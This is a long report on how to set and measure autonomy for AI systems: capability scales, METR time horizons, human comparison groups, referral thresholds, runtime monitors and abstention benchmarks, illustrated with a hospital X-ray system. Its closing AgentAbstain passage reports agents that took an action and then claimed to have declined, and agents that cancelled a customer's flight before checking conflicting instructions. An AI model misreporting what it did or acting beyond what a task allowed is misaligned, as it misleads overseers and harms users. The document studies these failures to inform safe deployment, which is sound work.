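Other opponents disagree about how long full autonomy should be refused. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes fully autonomous agents built on language models as too risky for complex real-world work "at this stage of development", which leaves room for later evidence. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit because they think some of their arguments will always hold, so no gate, however demanding, could satisfy them.

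Adewumi and colleagues also define full autonomy differently, as a system setting its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Yet they also consider weapons one level lower, which only adapt to their surroundings, an existential threat if nobody responsible oversees them. This suggests that they worry more about a system's power and the lack of oversight than about its autonomy level.

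### Mistaking a demonstration for readiness

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls for human oversight based on how ready AI systems are. She argues that people overrate these systems because they don't understand how brittle they are, meaning how easily they fail outside a narrow set of conditions. In one experiment she cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision program misclassified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

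Her explanation is that people use two kinds of reasoning and learned models use only one. A driver who sees a few traces of a lane marking through snow works from what is visible (bottom-up reasoning) and fills in the rest from experience (top-down reasoning). A learned model does only the first, matching patterns in its sensor data. Her example is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017. A lorry ahead of it backed up slowly, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't reverse, and the two collided.

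Success in good conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in bad ones. Cummings thinks developers often confuse levels 6 and 7 on NASA's scale, because a test in a "relevant" environment sounds much like a test in a realistic one. She put self-driving cars at level 6, since companies had mostly demonstrated them in places like Arizona and California and the cars still couldn't handle rain or snow reliably. The confusion can be expensive. She cites a federal audit of military technologies rated level 7 that were really at level 6, which found that 60% of the growth in costs came after production had started.

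Her example of a new part in an old system is the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines grounded. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, so people treated the aircraft as mature. She estimates that its new control software was only at level 5 or 6, and says the whole aircraft should have had the same low grade.

Part of Cummings's argument is now out of date. The spread of driverless taxis shows that learned systems have got further than she expected, whether or not they reason from the top down. Her point about levels 6 and 7 holds up better because it concerns evidence. For example, a taxi service with a good record in Phoenix still has to show that it can handle a Minnesota winter.

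### Supervisors who miss things, and tasks that can't wait

Cummings wants significant human oversight of AI in safety-critical work, but some of the deaths she describes happened when drivers who were supposed to be supervising their cars weren't paying attention. Defenders of full autonomy can fairly ask critics to count such failures of supervision. Still, a supervisor who misses half of a system's errors catches the other half, so the failure rate alone is no reason to remove the supervisor. It becomes a reason if a company releases a worse system because it expects someone to be watching, or if the supervisors could prevent more harm by doing something else.

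Some tasks leave no time for anyone to step in. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so a spacecraft with an urgent fault can't wait for instructions. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for missions with such delays, as Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge. In a later study, the Defense Science Board listed the need for rapid decisions among the military problems that autonomy could ease.

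These cases count against a rule that a person must always be able to take over. They don't refute Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because a spacecraft can repair itself without supervision while staying within limits that engineers set beforehand.

### What a task-by-task scale can answer

The simplest defence of levels is that people need a short way to state a permission. A nurse who sees that a report needs a radiologist's approval knows not to act on it yet, and doesn't need to know how the radiologist and the software work together. This is close to Sheridan's original use of levels, which the Board did not object to. Feng and colleagues cite the argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, but they still keep a top level in their own scale and use levels to tell other developers how an agent will behave. Levels do more harm when engineers treat them as targets.

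Granting permission one task at a time also answers the Board's complaint that a system can be at several levels at once, because each task has its own stage. Permissions can also be separate for each phase of a mission, such as take-off and landing. This approach doesn't help with the cyberattack, where the work can't be divided into tasks, and it doesn't account for the new work that each permission creates for people.

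A task-by-task scale only partly answers the objection to full autonomy. The hospital could always require approval for reports on emergency films, however good the system's record becomes. But somebody has to set that limit, because a rule that promotes every task with good enough results will eventually promote the dangerous ones too.

The permissions also work only if the agent can't change them. An agent that can write and run any code could perform a task that isn't on the list, or edit the list. Anyone who wants to grant autonomy by task therefore has to accept the narrower version of Mitchell and colleagues' ban first.

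Brittleness is also a problem within each task. A narrower task is easier to test in realistic conditions, as Cummings would want, but the X-ray system could still misread the first film that shows a new kind of pacemaker.

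## Comparing a system's level with human performance

A radiologist might also misread the first film that shows a new kind of pacemaker, and hospitals employ radiologists anyway. A simpler test for the X-ray system might therefore be whether it reads films at least as well as the people who read them now. If it does, the hospital could let it work alone, even if it can't handle every case.

Human performance is a useful standard for comparison partly because it is familiar. A hospital manager knows roughly what to expect from a trainee or from a consultant with twenty years' experience, but "94% accurate" means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the films were to read. The OECD ties its AI scales to human abilities for much the same reason, so that policy makers can gauge what part AI might play in education, work and everyday life. The comparison is also useful because a hospital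 that turns the system down still needs someone to read the films, and that person makes mistakes too.

The difficulty is in deciding which people to compare the system with, and on what. Researchers have given very different answers.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) aims to replace that single threshold with a series of levels, much as SAE International did for driving. The levels are based on the share of people a system outperforms.

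| Level | Standard | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None |
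| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. For reading chest X-rays, they would presumably be radiologists, so a level 2 system would read the films at least as well as the median radiologist.

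The columns separate narrow systems, built for a defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. (The AI Watch charts plot readiness against a similar axis of generality.) A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so they placed the models at level 1 overall. Those ratings are now out of date because models have improved greatly since then, particularly at mathematics and programming.

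Morris and colleagues don't give testers a benchmark for their scale, a list of the tasks that count as general, or the share of those tasks that a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

"Levels of AGI" grades a system on what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because law or ethics may keep a capable system out of service. A system may perform worse in service than its level suggests. The paper rates DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but suggests it might be only Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write descriptions that produced its best work.

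A second scale describes how people and AI work together.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Performance likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The person is in full control and hands over routine sub-tasks | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI takes a substantial role, but only when the person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
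| 3. Collaborator | They coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or beyond |

"Levels of AGI" treats autonomy as a choice, as Feng and colleagues do. Better performance "unlocks" more autonomous ways of using a system, but that doesn't mean people should use them. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people would still need ordinary cars for driving lessons and tests.

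This is the most useful part of the paper for the hospital. The entries in the table's last column are predictions, though they are easy to misread as requirements, and Morris and colleagues offer no trials to support them. They also think the top three levels may work well only if the system has certain other abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help, which a ranking against radiologists on ordinary films doesn't test.

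### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in 2025, use nine five-level scales instead of a single ranking. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence.

Specialists wrote each scale by choosing the dimensions that make a task hard, reviewing the available tests and example systems, and describing what a system can do at each level. They then judged where current AI stood. They had far more evidence in some domains than in others. The language team had thousands of tests to draw on and sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers divide the field. For creativity, the team relied on examples because no comprehensive benchmark existed.

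The language scale combines six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, the forms of communication, the number of languages, and the system's ability to use knowledge, to reason and to learn.

| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, with no knowledge of the world | Text in one language | Follows rules that people write | Keyword search |
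| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences and solves basic problems, using one body of text | Two forms, in the languages with most data | Needs retraining, and perhaps a major redesign, to improve | Working out the structure of a sentence |
| 3 | Reliably understands and conveys the correct meaning, with some logic and social reasoning | Most forms, in a variety of languages | Improves through further training and adjustment | Scoring essays |
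| 4 | Interprets context and analyses complex subjects, using knowledge on the scale of the web | All forms, in very diverse languages, including some with little data | Learns continuously, with no significant redesign between major versions | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, and thinks critically using up-to-date knowledge | Any language, learned on the spot from a small sample | Learns throughout its life, adapting as it goes | Describing videos |

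The OECD placed the most advanced language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, at about level 3. These models had wide knowledge but struggled with reasoning and nuance, and they stopped learning after training. It placed Siri at the low end of level 2.

The typical tasks in the last column match the levels only roughly, and a system can be ahead on one dimension and behind on another. ChatGPT, for example, is not rated level 4, although people use it mainly for dialogue, a typical level 4 task. Some dimensions are also irrelevant to a particular job. A hospital that needs reports in English doesn't need a system that handles many languages. Continuous learning could even be a drawback, because a system that changed itself every day would soon differ from the one the hospital had tested.

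Ratings in the other domains were just as mixed. In social interaction, GPT-4o (then the model behind ChatGPT) and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both rated level 2. GPT-4o was better at remembering past exchanges and solving social problems, while AIBO had a body and some sense of identity. In problem solving, traditional planning programs were rated level 2, although they outperformed people at well-defined work such as logistics. Language models could understand problems described in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. In creativity, the best systems reached level 3.

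These ratings are for systems from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current models can do. The top levels also require somewhat more than people can do. One requires learning any language on the spot from a small sample, and level 5 of the social scale requires an unlimited memory of past interactions. A system could therefore match people in practice and still fall short of level 5.

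### People on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can also give people and machines the same tests and put both on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have results on every benchmark, so the method relies on the benchmarks that models share. If one model has results on tests A and B, and another has results on B and C, their results on B help show how hard A is relative to C. Models score higher for doing better on harder tests.

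General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to an early version of this scale. The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, grouped the people who took them, and entered each group as if it were another model.

| Group | Who they were | Score | When leading models reached it, on the lab's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
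| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people working outside their field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts with pooled answers | 2.97 | Not yet reached |
| Top performer | Elite performers, such as an olympiad medallist | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

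GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's database, scored 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. Stronger models have come out since.

The human figures in this table are based on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. On the hardest section of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the "top performer" was one person with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the "skilled generalist" was one computer science student. The lab's forecast range of May 2027 to March 2028 does not account for uncertainty about the top performers' score.

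Using a single scale is also a problem because a person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about space or time, but models that solve such problems have often failed such questions. The lab therefore removed eight of the 38 benchmarks in its database, mostly tests that people find easy and models found hard. When it left them in, average people scored higher than experts, largely because only the average people had taken the easy tests. The sensible remedy is to use several scales, as the lab suggests.

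One reader objected that models clearly hadn't overtaken the average person, because average people still had jobs. The lab replied that its result is about accuracy on closed-ended test questions, on which leading models had done better than real experts with limited time. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but anyone who reads only the table will take "domain expert level" to mean much more.

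A system can rank high against people and still fail often. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, teams of specialists and exceptional students collectively solved 35% in four and a half hours with internet access. A system that solved 40% would have beaten their combined score while failing to solve most of the problems.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, compares models with people by time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, before a model fails too often. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes an average of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way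 to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon", h, is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Its horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes. Few employers would let someone who failed at half their tasks, or even a fifth, work unsupervised. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the slope b of the logistic curve is about 0.84, and the curve gives horizons of roughly 30 minutes at 95% success and 4 minutes at 99%.

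Those last two figures are only rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to its difficulty for AI. Both extrapolated figures fall in or near that range, where length is a poor guide to reliability.

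A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. As with pass^k, a manager needs to know which of these groups a task belongs to.

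The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR has to include tasks a model fails to find the model's limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

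The human times are another source of error. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used unrealistic tasks and a very small, biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, measures how much errors in these times could matter. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress would barely change, because the error would affect old and new models alike. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

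A time horizon can't establish that an agent performs as well as people. METR's horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and most task lengths are based on how long people took when they succeeded. Judging whether the agent is more reliable than the professionals would also require knowing how often they failed.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and comes with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. The people who attempt them know as little about the project as a new employee would, so someone already familiar with the work could finish sooner. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

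Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

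Agents succeed less often in everyday work than their time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR and OpenAI tested different tasks and may have counted success differently, so the gap can't be measured exactly by comparing their results. OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, but they are still closer to what an employer needs to know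 because they come from work that somebody wanted done.

### Equal averages, different mistakes

Even if a fair test showed that the X-ray system made mistakes as often as radiologists, the hospital couldn't conclude that it was safe to remove the radiologists.

A system can have the same overall error rate as radiologists and still miss more tumours. In a hypothetical comparison, the system and a group of radiologists read the same 10,000 films, and each side gets 200 wrong, or 2%. The radiologists miss 10 tumours, while the system misses 40, almost all of them behind the heart. The totals are equal because the system overlooks fewer old rib fractures.

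It also matters that the system's mistakes are concentrated. Two radiologists have different blind spots, so a second reader would catch some of the first one's misses. If the system gives the same answer every time, running it again would catch none. A faulty update would also affect every film until somebody noticed, while a tired radiologist may have one bad shift. But once the hospital knows about a concentrated weakness, it can, for instance, ask a radiologist to check the area behind the heart on every film.

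A test of single steps that gives no chance to correct mistakes can also score an agent and a person as equal even though they would perform differently on long jobs. By the same arithmetic as pass^k, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent steps without a mistake. A person who is just as accurate at first but corrects half of her mistakes before going on effectively gets 97.5% of the steps right and finishes about 60% of these jobs without a lasting error.

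### What makes a comparison fair

A hospital comparing a system with its radiologists should give both the same films, chosen at random from those it receives. It should add extra examples of rare and dangerous conditions and score those separately. The correct answers need to come from an independent check, such as a later scan or a biopsy, because the radiologists would score 100% by definition if the hospital used their original reports.

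*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools. This shows which does the set task better, but not necessarily which would do better at work. Radiologists, for example, can normally look at earlier scans and telephone the ward. If the system can do neither, a test that also denies these to the radiologists will make the system look better than it would be in use. Time limits have a similar effect, because a radiologist who has to read a film in 20 seconds may miss things she would find in two minutes. For a decision about deployment, each side should have the information and time it would have at work.

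The report of the comparison should also name the human group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That is reasonable for general abilities but useless for reading chest X-rays, which most adults can't do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with dementia, which would make the human level easier for AI to reach. It uses human data to define the units of a scale, like the metre or the degree Celsius, and then gives each group of people and each AI system a profile across several abilities.

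The choice of human comparison group can reverse the result, even among highly educated people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 22% for people with doctoral training in other fields. One group of experts in the right fields scored 70%, and another scored 81%. A model that scored 75% would be above the first two groups and below the third, so its maker could honestly describe it as either above or below "PhD level".

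For the X-ray system, the most important comparison may be with radiologists who use it. Morris and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars. If the realistic alternative to a self-driving car is a car with driver assistance, a driver with that assistance is a more informative baseline than a driver without any modern safety aids. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 4% of serious findings, the system alone misses 3%, and radiologists who check the system's drafts miss 2%. The system does better than radiologists working alone, but removing the radiologists who check its drafts would raise the share of missed findings from 2% to 3%. The hospital has to measure how often radiologists miss findings when they use the system, because those who trust the drafts too much could do worse than the system alone.

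### The cost of demanding more than people can do

A hospital that insists on near-perfection before it removes supervision may also harm patients. Suppose it reads 20,000 films a year. Radiologists make a serious mistake on 1% of them and the system on 0.7%, but the hospital waits a year for a version that lowers the system's rate to 0.3%. If the radiologists work without the system in the meantime, patients suffer 60 more serious mistakes than they would have with the first version. Supporters of driverless cars make a similar argument from crash rates.

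The argument is a sound objection to any standard that ignores how well people do now, but it assumes that the choice is between the system alone and radiologists alone. If radiologists who check the drafts make serious mistakes on 0.5% of films, letting the system work unsupervised would cause 40 extra serious mistakes a year, and waiting for the better version would be safer. It can also be reasonable to require the system to do better than radiologists, for example because one fault could harm many patients before anybody finds it.

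The case for accepting an imperfect system is strongest where no radiologist is available. If a junior doctor reads the emergency films at night and makes serious mistakes on 3% of them, a system that makes such mistakes on 0.7% could prevent a good deal of harm, even though the hospital would be right to keep a radiologist checking the system's reports during the day. Before leaving the system to work alone at night, the hospital should test how well the junior doctor reads films with the help of the system's drafts, because the two together may do better than either alone.

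## Handing cases to a person at the limits of the domain

A system that reads X-rays better than a junior doctor on average will still read some of them badly. Bounded autonomy is safe only if the system or a separate check identifies those X-rays and a person then reads them correctly, sometimes at short notice. A comparison of average error rates tests neither the identification nor the person's reading.

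### Three ways to decide which films to refer

A fixed check on inputs is the easiest to trust. The hospital's software can read the patient's age and the scanner type from each image file, and send a radiologist every film of a child and every film from a scanner other than Type A or B. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly, and it works even when the model is confidently wrong. But it covers only the conditions somebody thought of, and it relies on the file being right, so it would miss films from a portable scanner that labels them "Type A".

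Some limits are harder to check than others. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a Level 4 car designed only for motorways, in daytime and good weather. The car can use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway, but it needs cameras to check for fog. If a learned model interprets the images, that check will make mistakes too.

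Chow's rule uses the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates the idea to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. Suppose a wrong X-ray report costs the hospital 500, in whatever unit it likes, and a referral costs 10 in radiologists' time. The system should refer a film when the expected cost of releasing its report is higher than the cost of a referral:

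500 × p(error) > 10, or p(error) > 2%

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the estimates are accurate, only this threshold minimises the expected cost. If the system is overconfident by 2 percentage points on every film, it won't refer a film until the true risk of error passes 4%.

For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a film shows a tumour, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of c, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. Here c is 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02, so the system reports a tumour if the probability of one is above 98%, reports none if it is below 2%, and refers everything in between. It doesn't need to distinguish 98.5% from 99.9%, because the decision is the same. This form of the rule treats a false alarm and a missed tumour as equally costly. If a missed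 tumour cost 2,000 instead, the system should report no tumour only when the probability of one was below 0.5%.

Learning to defer also takes the person's errors into account. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, in which a program learns which cases to send to a human expert. With the hospital's costs, the rule becomes

500 × p(system wrong) > 10 + 500 × p(radiologist wrong)

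Under learning to defer, the system refers a film only if the radiologist's chance of error is more than 2 percentage points lower than its own. If a film is so blurred that the system has a 20% chance of error and the radiologist 19%, Chow's rule refers it and learning to defer doesn't, though the hospital should probably retake the X-ray. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the best policy therefore doesn't always defer where the model is most uncertain. However, the hospital needs to know how often its radiologists are wrong on each kind of film. It will have little data on rare conditions, and error rates may differ between the day and night shifts.

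### Coverage and selective risk

Referring more films usually makes the remaining ones safer but saves less work. Two measures describe this trade-off:

coverage = films the system handles ÷ all films

selective risk = errors among the films it handles ÷ films it handles

Suppose 1,000 films fall into three groups, and the system estimates its error risk correctly for each.

| Films | Error risk | Expected errors |
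|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 |

If the system handles every film, the hospital can expect 27.5 errors, which cost 13,750. Only the last group is above the 2% threshold. Referring that group leaves 7.5 expected errors among 900 films, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 0.83%. The errors then cost 3,750 and the referrals 1,000, for a total of 4,750. Referring the middle group as well would save 2,250 in errors but cost 3,000 in radiologists' time.

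This comparison assumes the radiologist makes no errors. If she got 5% of the hard films wrong, the total would rise to 7,250, which is still much better than letting the system handle everything. Referring the hard films would stop being worthwhile if she got 18% of them wrong.

Now suppose that 50 more films arrive from an unfamiliar scanner. The system rates their error risk at 0.5% but actually gets 20% of them wrong. It handles all 50, which adds 10 expected errors. The total rises to 17.5 expected errors among 950 films, and selective risk more than doubles to 1.84%. The system gives no warning, because its own estimates add up to fewer than 8 errors. Coverage rises slightly, to 90.5%, so a manager who watched only that figure would think things had improved.

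Models often lose accuracy on data from unfamiliar equipment. The National Academies mention studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners were less accurate on images from other machines.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates rejecting a case because its answer is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. Chow's rule can handle ambiguous films if the system's estimates are good, but it can't handle films from the new scanner, because the estimates for those are wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point mathematically for AI agents that can hand over a task partway through an answer. The extra loss from bad handovers depends on how well calibrated the agent is. A well-calibrated agent is right 98% of the time when it estimates a 98% chance of being right. "Confidently wrong" predictions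 are the main obstacle, and better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for routing tasks.

### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

A fixed check on scanner type would have caught those 50 films, provided the files listed the correct scanner. To catch changes that no rule covers, engineers can build a detector that compares each input with the training data.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined such a detector with two other checks on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. A fixed check rejected a picture if the aircraft's position or tilt was outside the range for a normal landing. An appearance check measured brightness, colour saturation, detail and the amount of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme for the training set. The last check rejected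 a picture if the signals inside the model didn't resemble those from its correct detections.

The checks were tested on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the model hadn't seen. The last column of the table gives the selective risk, calculated from the reported numbers.

| Checks used | Errors that got through, as a share of all pictures | Correct results wrongly rejected, as a share of all pictures | Selective risk |
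|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Fixed check | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Appearance check | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Check inside the model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The checks together stopped almost half the errors, but they also rejected 41% of the pictures, and the model had got about three-quarters of those right. The error rate was 17.7% among the remaining pictures, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for the full set. The checks left errors in 10.5% of all pictures, and rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left errors in 12.0%.

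Dario and colleagues chose simple checks to illustrate their categories, so better ones may exist. The fixed check is also meant to reject pictures outside the approved conditions, even if the model reads them correctly. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use.

The appearance check worked much better against some kinds of deliberate damage than others. In the heaviest simulated fog, it cut errors from 29.3% of pictures to 1.2%, though it rejected nearly 95% of the pictures to do so. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it cut errors only from 38.6% to 32.7%, presumably because the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

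According to the National Academies, no detector is likely to catch every unfamiliar input, because a model learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in some other feature, the model may represent it as familiar. Engineers can test a detector on unusual examples they have set aside, but they can't check before deployment that future surprises will resemble those examples.

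An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring safety directly. For example, a car that doesn't recognise a lorry could keep driving as long as it can keep a safe distance. This could avoid many false alarms in driving, where the car can measure the distance. The hospital has no measurement that would immediately show whether a report was safe.

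### Whether language models know when to stop

Language models have more ways to identify a case they can't handle, because they can detect that a question makes no sense or that a document is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. In one example, a dog's owner gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the information needed to solve the problem.

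Larger models were hardly better at declining. Further training in step-by-step reasoning, which improved accuracy on answerable questions, reduced correct refusals by 24% on average in two models. The models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not act on it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are better evidence of a difficulty in training than of how current models behave.

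DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or keep a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. The stated accuracy at which a model would act about half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted line implies that the model would pass most cases to a person even at 100%.

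They then left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed cases on. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some decisions about abusive comments.

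Giving a model the costs helped if it also had time to reason. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about whether to refer rose from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model made almost no mistakes after the researchers trained it to write out the cost calculation. However, it took the accuracy figure from the prompt, and when they removed that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught it to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which the hospital would need.

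AI agents have a harder problem because they may discover a reason to stop only after they have started. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer environments. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, but an agent should complete one and either decline the other or ask for clarification. For example, two records might agree about a document's date in the first task and conflict in the second. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

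The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at dealing with conflicting evidence. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as by sending money, than when they were only asked for information.

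In 17.8% of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent did nothing harmful but also didn't clearly refuse or ask for help, so a person might not have known there was a problem. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have declined. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem only came to light during the task, 74% of failures happened after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool, so better detection alone would not have prevented them.

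*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses "earliness" to mean that a warning comes while the agent can still recover. Instead of handing over the task, an agent can also ask a person a question and continue. It should ask only if the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the decision, even if the agent is less sure about something else.

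These results come from artificial tasks that other models wrote, and Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. But three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed. Half the tasks call for stopping, which is probably far more than in most jobs, so the scores don't predict an agent's error rate at work. Newer models may do better, as recent Claude models declined correctly 13 points more often than earlier ones, and recent Gemini models did so 22 points more often.

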